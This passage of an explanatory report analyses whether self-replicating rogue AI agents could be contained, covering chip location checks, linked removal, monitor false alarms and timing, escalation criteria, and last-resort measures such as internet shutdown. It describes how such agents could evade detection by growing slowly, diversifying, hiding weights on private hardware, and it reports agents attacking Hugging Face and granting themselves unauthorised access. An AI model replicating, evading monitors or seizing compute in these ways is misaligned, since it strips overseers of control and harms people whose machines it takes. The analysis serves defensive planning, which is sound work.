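The US Congress is considering location checks in the Chip Security Act, which aims to stop chip smuggling to China. The act is one of three chip-security bills that could become part of the annual defence bill (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee signalled support for a group of bills to restrict chip sales to China (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026), which makes it more likely that some chip measures will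 pass.

The bill allows several methods, including inspections, statements by companies and signals sent by the chip. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, has called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, told reporters that Nvidia representatives had privately said the company could meet them. Nvidia has not confirmed this.

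Responders could use a signal to locate a chip within minutes, whereas an inspection would show them only where it was on the day of the visit. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the bill asks for "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be random, so companies could move chips beforehand. The version Rehman quotes gives the government up to a year to introduce the requirements. It covers only chips sent to or moved within foreign countries, so it would not help locate a copy of the agent running in an American data centre.

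### Linked removal

Finding one copy can reveal others. Two accounts may share a payment card, or a copy's records may list the machines on which it started other copies. Defenders can use such links to remove copies in groups, in a process similar to contact tracing.

Farmers and hospitals already work this way. In examples Trapman and Bootsma discuss, a farmer who finds one animal with swine fever has the whole herd culled. When a hospital finds one patient carrying a resistant bacterium, staff test everybody on the ward and isolate the carriers. The testing misses patients who have already gone home, just as a provider that closes a group of accounts misses copies of the agent that have moved elsewhere.

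Suppose each copy that responders investigate leads them to m new ones on average, and they follow the links from those too. If m is below 1, each original discovery leads to the removal of 1/(1 − m) copies in total. This is the formula for the size of an outbreak that dies out, with m in place of R. An m of 0.5 doubles the number removed, and an m of 0.9 multiplies it by ten. If m is above 1, responders can trace most of the population by following the links.

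If the team could follow up 50 original discoveries a day, an m of 0.5 would raise its removal capacity to 100 copies a day and its threshold from 144 copies to 289. An m of 0.9 would raise the threshold to 1,443 and make the deadline 6.6 days later. These figures assume that removing linked copies takes almost no extra work, which is plausible if a provider can close all the accounts at once but not if somebody has to visit each machine.

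Links shorten the search, so they can help even when every removal takes the same amount of work. In the earlier example with limited capacity, reducing the average time to find and remove a copy from two days to one raised the threshold from 44 copies to 94.

Diversity among copies weakens this advantage. If an outbreak consists of five groups that use different models, providers and accounts, finding one group may not help the team find the other four. Suppose each group starts from one copy and has an 87% chance of being contained. All five would be contained only about half the time, even if handling five groups at once didn't slow the team down. The last group noticed would have about 80 copies on average, compared with 36 for a single group.

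But diversity has a disadvantage for the agents too. Copies that collaborate or share money have to communicate, which links them. In Crawley and Tanaka's worked example, a population needed about 463 copies to grow. If 1,000 copies split into three equal groups that had no contact, each group would have about 333 copies and would shrink. A population that depends on collaboration therefore can't easily protect itself from linked removal by splitting up.

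### False alarms

A spreading agent may rent several GPUs, download an open-weight model and start more agents. Thousands of legitimate customers do the same every day. A provider can catch more copies of the agent by making its monitoring more sensitive, but it will also flag more legitimate customers.

Every false alarm uses up time that responders could spend on a real one. Suppose a provider has a million accounts and its monitoring wrongly flags 0.1% of them per day. That makes 1,000 false alarms a day. If staff can investigate only 200 alerts a day, they will look at about one in five. If the monitor flags 1% of the agent's copies per day, staff would then discover only 0.2%, and the chance of containment would fall from 87% to 34%. Ranking alerts by how suspicious they are would help, as long as real copies tended to rank near the top.

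A monitor's timing also matters. The benchmark *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, January 2026) tests when monitors raise the alarm as well as whether they do. Language models wrote its 9,429 records of coding agents at work, based on 127 patterns of real incidents. In some records, the agent starts doing something harmful and unauthorised, such as leaking data or diverting computing power, and the researchers marked the step where this began.

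Their main measure is the early intervention rate. Of the harmful runs that a monitor flags, it is the share flagged no earlier than the first harmful step and no more than three steps after it. An earlier alert doesn't count, because the agent has not done anything wrong yet. The researchers compared four monitors on 108 harmful runs and 108 harmless ones:

| Monitor | Harmful runs flagged | Early intervention rate | Harmless runs flagged |
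|---|---|---|---|
| 847 fixed patterns | 86% | 23% | 78% |
| 23 types of behavioural limit | 24% | 8% | 25% |
| Fixed patterns, with a language model for unclear cases | 76% | 40% | 44% |
| Language model alone | 95% | 89% | 6% |

The fixed patterns flagged 86% of the harmful runs, but their timing was no better than chance, since alerts at random steps would have had an early intervention rate of 24%. On average, the patterns raised the alarm five steps before anything harmful happened. Multiplying the first two columns shows that they caught only 20% of all harmful runs in time, compared with 85% for the language model.

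Even the language model would raise many false alarms if harmful runs were rare. Felicia and colleagues calculate that if 8.1% of runs were harmful, about 60% of its alerts would be real, compared with 9% for the fixed patterns. If only one run in 10,000 were harmful, the language model would raise about 590 alerts for every real case. The true number could be lower, because each harmless run in the test used the same task as a harmful one and so may have been harder to distinguish from harmful runs than everyday work would be.

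The benchmark measures timing in steps, so it can't provide a detection delay in hours. It also doesn't include agents that copy themselves between machines. The closest category is unauthorised use of computing power, where the language model had an early intervention rate of 100%, but from only about 18 runs. Its rate was lowest, at 72%, when agents gave themselves more access than they were allowed. To use such a monitor, a developer or provider needs to see each step, and nobody can see the steps of a copy running on a stranger's computer.

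### Sharing information and deciding to act

Suppose nobody recognises the spread until two companies have each noticed a copy and shared their findings. With 1% of copies noticed per day and a two-day response delay, the chance of containment falls from 87% to 61%. If recognition takes three sightings, the chance is 34%, the same as if monitoring were five times worse.

Delays in passing on a warning have a similar effect. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes requiring developers of the most advanced AI systems to tell a government agency about an incident within 24 hours of discovering it. The agency could then coordinate an emergency response. If a warning took the full 24 hours and the response took another two days, the chance of containment would be 76%. If the warning took a week, about as long as OpenAI and Hugging Face needed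 to connect their parts of the July attack, the chance would be 14%. The duty would apply only to developers, although a cloud provider or a victim may notice a copy first.

Somebody also has to decide that the evidence is strong enough to act on. In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no consensus on the best warning signs of a loss of control, and no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. Detection relied on tests before release and on monitoring by developers, with little independent checking. Somani and colleagues warn that containment measures may not work if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the risk.

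Somani and colleagues recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. They also recommend that governments share more information, including about who is using large amounts of compute, and consider requiring incident reports. They advise developers to write down in advance who will decide what, and to hold regular exercises. These measures would mainly shorten the response delay. They would have been relevant to OpenAI's alert of 27 June 2026, when staff saw the agents' activity but advised against stopping the test.

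Criteria based on visible harm could be met too late to contain a population that doubles every two days. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* describes graded warning levels. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use, level 3 requires a consistent pattern across several deployments, and level 4 includes widespread incidents and measurable harm. These levels are sensible for following a slow trend, but the population in the example would grow from 36 copies to 144 in four days, so responders who waited for level 4 might miss the deadline.

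*When should an AI incident trigger an international response* instead proposes escalating as soon as model weights have been taken or a developer has lost control, before anybody has confirmed harm, because the time to intervene is short and no single organisation can see everything. This would cause more false alarms, so the first actions should cause little disruption and be easy to reverse. For example, pausing a suspicious account for a few hours does much less damage than disconnecting a data centre.

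### Growing fast or staying unnoticed

An agent that grows more slowly may attract less attention. Whether this helps the agent depends on how far δ falls relative to r. If halving the growth rate also halves δ, the population will be the same size on average at first detection but will take twice as long to reach that size.

Slower growth also makes the responders' job easier. If the doubling time is four days instead of two, the team's threshold rises from 144 copies to 289, and the population grows by only 41% during the two-day response delay. The deadline for noticing the population therefore moves from 72 copies to 204. To keep the same 13% chance of escaping containment, δ would have to fall from 1% per day to about 0.18%, making the population almost six times harder to notice.

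Waiting also risks detection. If a population stops growing at 20 copies but each copy remains as visible as before, somebody will notice one after five days on average.

Under some kinds of monitoring, an agent gains nothing by growing slowly. When a provider checks every new account, its chance of catching a copy depends on how many copies start, not how fast they start. Czuppon and colleagues analyse a similar case, the first detection of the Alpha variant of COVID-19. They assumed that health services detected about 25% of infections and sequenced 4.2% of the samples, so roughly one infection in 95 would reveal the variant, however slowly it spread. In the example with a two-day doubling time, noticing 1% of copies per day is equivalent to catching about 2.9% of new copies as they start. A provider that caught copies as they started would detect the agent at the same size even if it grew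 more slowly.

Fast growth is harder to catch in time. At the two-hour doubling time implied by Palisade's laboratory results, the team's threshold is about six copies. If people noticed 1% of copies per day, they would detect the outbreak before that point about 0.5% of the time, even if they responded immediately. To restore the 87% chance, somebody would have to notice each copy within about six hours on average and start removal at once.

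## Can containment be lost for good?

Each deadline calculated so far applies only to a particular response. A team that misses its deadline might still contain the agent later with more people or better tools. Some researchers argue that a spreading agent could become impossible to contain with any response society would accept. Critics think humans would keep the advantage because they own nearly all the compute.

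The two sides often mean different things by losing containment. People could lose the ability to eradicate an agent but still suppress it. Society already lives with many diseases and computer worms that nobody has eradicated, but it has no experience of AI agents that keep multiplying whatever people do.

### The case for a permanent loss

*We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (Segerie, 2024) argues that it would probably be too late to contain an agent that could pay for itself, copy itself and adapt to avoid shutdown once the public had its weights. People would share the weights over file-sharing networks, and nobody could delete every copy. Shutting down the internet would stop food deliveries to cities, and the agent could still spread again from a single copy that had lain dormant on a private computer or that somebody had newly started.

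Segerie makes an exception for early agents that adapt poorly, which people could perhaps stop if they caused enough disruption. For an agent that adapts fully, Segerie puts the chance of a gradual, irreversible loss of control at 60%, mainly because of natural selection. Copies that avoid shutdown leave more successors, so the population should get better at surviving and its goals should shift toward survival. This part of the argument works only if agents change their weights, software or instructions and pass the changes on, because selection has no effect among exact copies.

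Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, similarly warned in May 2026 that rogue AIs would soon be impossible to shut down because they could copy themselves onto thousands of machines worldwide (reported by Landymore in *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*). Palisade's timed chain of copies had spanned four countries, which the team called a jurisdictional nightmare for anyone trying to shut down such an agent.

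Palisade also published a simulator that extends its laboratory results to an unlimited supply of targets. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that Claude Opus produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours in this simulator, a doubling about every 53 minutes. Palisade calls this an upper limit, but it may be too high even as an upper limit. It seems to be based on every copy performing as well as Opus, but in the tests Opus installed a weaker model. At the growth rate calculated earlier for Qwen3.6-27B, which did copy itself, twelve hours would produce about 85 copies.

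Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert quoted by Landymore, doubts that Palisade's results would carry over to a company with even moderate monitoring. O'Reilly compares the targets to "soft jelly" and points out that sending 100 gigabytes across a company's network for each new copy would be very noticeable. This is a good objection for company networks, but it matters less on rented servers, where customers download large models every day.

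In September 2026 the head of Anthropic warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Amodei argues that the agents that attacked Hugging Face did little damage, but that a more capable group just as willing to attack strangers could have caused a catastrophe. He adds that AI has advanced much faster since the summer because it now helps to build its successors.

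Amodei's forecast concerns what a swarm could seize, which people might still be able to take back. Most hijacked computers couldn't run a large model, so the agents would use them as tools rather than run copies of themselves on them. These computers could stay infected for years, as machines with Conficker did, but they would receive no new commands once responders had removed the agents controlling them.

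### Finding the last copy

Segerie's argument needs only one survivor. Suppose 100 copies lie hidden around the world, and a sweep finds each of them with a probability of 99%. The sweep misses one copy on average, and the chance that at least one survives is

1 − 0.99^100 = 63%

If a sweep has a 99% chance of finding each hidden copy, independently of the others, it would miss about ten out of 1,000 copies on average, and its chance of finding every one would be about 1 in 23,000. Even with only 100 copies, responders would need a 99.95% chance of finding each one to have a 95% chance of finding them all.

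A second sweep of the same quality would reduce the 63% to 1%, but only if a copy that escaped the first was no harder to find than the others. But it would probably have escaped because it was on private hardware or in a country that doesn't cooperate, so the second sweep would likely miss it too.

The calculation also assumes that the sweep misses each copy independently. If all 100 copies depended on the same account, responders might find all of them or none, and the chance of a survivor could be as low as 1%.

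Stored weights are even harder to find than running copies, so Segerie is on firm ground about eradication, at least for open-weight models.

### When a survivor starts a new outbreak

A surviving copy can restart the spread only if R is still above 1. The sweep may have brought R below 1, because responders would probably also repair flaws, close accounts and learn what to look for.

If these measures have lowered R to 0.8, a survivor's line would average five copies in total, including the survivor, before dying out. If R is above 1 and copies start others at a constant rate, each survivor has a 1 − 1/R chance of starting a lasting outbreak. For the sweep of 100 hidden copies, the chance of a lasting outbreak is 28% at an R of 1.5 and 45% at an R of 2.5, compared with a 63% chance that at least one copy survives. If copies have to collaborate to spread, a lone survivor is even less likely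 to start a lasting outbreak.

A reservoir makes this less reassuring because it can keep producing new starts. Suppose stored weights lead to one new running copy a month. At an R of 1.5, each has a one in three chance of taking hold, so the chance that at least one does within a year is over 99%. At an R of 0.8, the same reservoir would lead to about 60 copies in total over the year. If each lasted ten days, fewer than two would be running at any time on average.

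Because of the reservoir, responders can never finish containing the agent, but they can keep the number of copies very low as long as they hold R below 1.

They would have to do so everywhere. If one country with plenty of GPUs made no effort, R could stay above 1 there. The population would grow until it ran out of machines or customers, and it could keep sending copies to other countries. Those countries could still prevent the copies from multiplying, but could not stop new ones from arriving.

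R would also change over time. Old weights don't improve by themselves, and the flaws a model knew how to exploit gradually disappear, which would lower R. But better software can make the same weights more capable, and falling hardware prices would let more machines run them. A file that was harmless one year might be dangerous a few years later, or a dangerous one might become harmless.

### Can a rogue agent pay its way?

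The main objection to Segerie's argument is economic. An agent needs compute to run, and companies, governments and criminals all want the same compute. Many of them run better models and pay less for each chip because they buy in bulk. The essay *The Agentic Clusterfuck* argues that a lone agent couldn't survive this competition, because any firm could start a new AI worker for less than the agent needs to keep running. Turning to crime wouldn't help either, since cartels and hostile intelligence agencies could use AI in the same way.

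The earlier example of copies that pay rent shows how strong this effect could be. Responders had to remove more than 5.6% of that population a day to make it shrink. Suppose competition from legitimate firms with cheaper compute cuts each copy's income from $50 a day to $40. Each copy's surplus after rent then falls from $14 to $4, and responders only have to remove more than 1.6% a day.

Large models are also expensive to host. A model with five terabytes of weights would need at least 63 H100 chips, with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Companies usually rent these chips in groups of eight, so one copy of the model would need 64. At the October 2026 price of $2.74 an hour per chip, that copy would cost about $4,200 a day. A 27-billion-parameter model fits on a single chip, but it would have to compete for work with much more capable models.

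The economic argument does not account for theft. An agent on a hijacked machine pays no rent, so the price of its work hardly matters. The machine's owner does lose money, which gives owners of expensive chips a strong incentive to notice and owners of cheap devices a weaker one. ABC News reports that Anthropic warned in October that small models may be months away from being able to replicate on small devices, and that such a replicator "would be challenging to shut down". Euronews' *Anthropic warns AI models will soon self-replicate on their own* (2026) describes the same prospect as spread beyond data centres, to machines where cloud companies have no accounts to close.

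*The Agentic Clusterfuck* treats AI-driven worms as almost inevitable. An agent that couldn't earn money legitimately might still spread as a worm, though a model small enough to run on cheap devices would probably be worse at breaking into well-defended ones.

### Shutting agents out

Critics of Segerie's essay also argued that an agent becomes easier to find as it runs more copies, and that it has to get past banks, suppliers and the police to buy a lot of compute. They thought that stopping crimes that raise money may be hard, but that stopping the agent from spending the money on compute should be easier.

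Others in the debate replied that large numbers of GPUs are already in private hands, and that some countries would keep selling and renting them freely. A population divided into many independent groups could also survive the loss of any one of them, much as insurgencies and criminal networks have survived long campaigns against them. In the most careful version of this reply, agents of roughly human ability would be hard to shut down completely, but suppliers could still keep them away from most GPUs, and from a growing share as newer chips replace the old ones.

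The two sides could therefore both be right if a small share of the world's compute remained out of control indefinitely. Even a small share could still run many agents. By the earlier estimate of Nvidia's shipments over four years, one per cent of data-centre GPUs would be 150,000 to 200,000 chips, enough to run the same number of copies of a small model.

A more pessimistic reply was that governments might not try very hard to suppress rogue agents. If most of the agents did little visible harm, officials might tolerate them, and suppression would then fail through neglect.

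Some critics thought replicating agents were the wrong thing to worry about, because companies will soon give millions of possibly unreliable models sensitive work, such as AI research. That may be a good reason to spend money elsewhere, but it isn't evidence about whether people could contain a spreading agent.

### Better tools for defenders

Defenders also get better AI, which can repair flaws before an agent finds them and search for copies faster than people can. The Decoder reports that Palisade expects AI agents to eventually do most of the work in both attack and defence, but considers it an open question which side will have the advantage. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, suggests that people may have to release their own agents onto the internet as "white blood cells".

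These tools can suppress a population without being perfect. If R is 2.5, they need to prevent just over 60% of new copies, or make copies disappear slightly more than 2.5 times as fast. To eradicate the population, they would have to reach every machine that holds a copy, including those whose owners never install updates. A patch already existed when the Slammer worm spread, so an AI that writes patches faster would not have stopped it unless it could also install them.

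Clark quotes Guan and colleagues saying that their worm has "no single point of control" that anyone could take offline. This fits the worm's design better than their main experiments, in which every agent relied on one shared pool of chips. An agent whose copies all ran their own weights would not depend on a shared pool, but each copy would need a suitable GPU, which would limit where it could hide.

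### Last-resort measures

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the research organisation RAND, examines drastic measures a government might take if ordinary responses failed. These measures would have worldwide reach, and the United States might be able to take them quickly and alone. The paper assumes an AI so dangerous that very large collateral damage could be acceptable.

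| Measure | What it would achieve | Collateral damage | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space | Damage electronics on the ground with an electromagnetic pulse | Power and communications fail over huge areas, and other nuclear powers may retaliate | Very doubtful |
| Withdrawing internet routes | Stop most traffic between networks | Severe harm to the economy and public services | Needs control of most major network companies, many of them abroad |
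| Shutting down the root name servers | Make website names stop working | Similar | More practical, but an agent might not need the names |
| Disconnecting exchange points and undersea cables | Slow long-distance traffic and perhaps isolate some regions | Similar | Complete disconnection is impossible |
| Programs that compete for compute | Leave the agent fewer machines | The programs may be hard to remove afterwards | Speculative |
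| AI that hunts copies | Remove copies from infected machines | People may lose control of the hunter | Speculative |

Electromagnetic pulses do not look like a decisive way to stop a spreading agent. Vermeer estimates that one explosion would produce a strong pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. A building with metal walls and no windows would reduce the field inside tenfold, and data centres might offer similar protection. Only a real explosion would show how much equipment would fail. The pulse might destroy the power supply and communications that people needed to fight the agent, while leaving it running on shielded machines.

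The internet was built to keep working when parts of it fail, which makes it hard to switch off. Twelve organisations run the 13 root name servers, which help computers turn names into numerical addresses. Vermeer considers shutting down these servers perhaps the most practical way to disrupt the internet, because nine of the twelve organisations are based in the US. But other servers keep their own records, so most lookups would fail only after about a day, and an agent could use the numerical addresses directly. Physical disconnection would involve more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 active or planned undersea cables, as well as satellites and private links. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic without stopping it.

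Even a complete internet shutdown would, in Vermeer's words, "contain, but not eradicate" the AI. Stopping its growth could still be useful. Suppose 1,000 copies are running, the population doubles every two days and responders can remove 50 a day. At that growth rate, they could contain at most 144 copies. With growth at zero, they could remove all 1,000 in 20 days, but they would have to find them without the internet, and everyone else would be without it too. Any copy they missed could start spreading again when the connection came back.

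Vermeer thinks the AI tools are more likely to work than the other options. A hunter AI could openly use whole data centres, while the rogue agent would have to hold on to scattered machines. But the hunter might need as much independence as the agent it was chasing, and the restrictions that kept it under control might also make it lose. The programs that compete for compute would also replicate themselves, so responders could end up with two populations to remove. Responders could build an off switch into these programs, but the rogue agent might find and use it.

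Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably against an AI that has already spread worldwide. Some responses might still work, because the analysis assumes a very capable opponent and deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre. A less capable agent might depend on website names or a few large exchanges. Vermeer also expects more from quick local and national action if countries have planned it together before a crisis.

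Countries would also need to agree on what they were fighting. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise in which participants advised the US president on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, a key need in shaping the international response was to establish who was behind the attack. OpenAI and Hugging Face took a week to do that for a single incident, even though both companies were willing to cooperate.

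### Suppression without eradication

The *Rogue Replication Timeline*, a variant of the AI 2027 scenario, describes a world where eradicating rogue AIs becomes impractical early on. In mid-2026 somebody releases an open-weight model that can replicate by itself. By November there are about 100,000 rogue AIs, and eliminating them all would mean shutting down most data centres, which governments reject as too expensive. Instead, governments monitor compute and concentrate on the most harmful agents. The rogue population reaches about a million by April 2027 and 1.7 million by mid-2027.

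This story was written to provoke discussion and is not evidence that these events will happen. Its first dates have already passed, and nobody has documented a self-sustaining population. It does illustrate a possible intermediate outcome, in which governments slow the spread without stopping it. A tenfold increase in five months means doubling about every six and a half weeks. The governments also measure success by harm instead of by the number of copies. Only 3% of the agents have destructive goals, partly because governments hunt those agents hardest. In the end, the US and China introduce secure hardware to cut rogue AIs off from compute, which suggests that even a very large population might still be contained.

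People would permanently lose suppression only if R stayed above 1 under every response they were willing to keep up. Undeletable weights alone can't cause this. The agents would also need a lasting supply of machines or money, and they would have to adapt at least as fast as defenders. Segerie's argument from natural selection bears on this, but nobody has tested it on agents that face a real attempt to remove them. The economic objection makes a permanent loss of suppression less likely, but it offers almost no hope of eradication, because a stored file can persist without income.

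Containment depends largely on whether defenders keep using better models than the agents do. In late 2025, AISI estimated that the leading companies' models were four to eight months ahead of open-weight models. That lead could disappear if the leading companies slowed down for a year and the developers of open-weight models didn't. Amodei's plan would slow the improvement of the most capable models, and so delay the more dangerous swarms the essay warns about. But unless open-weight developers slowed down too, it could also weaken the defence against agents built on their models.
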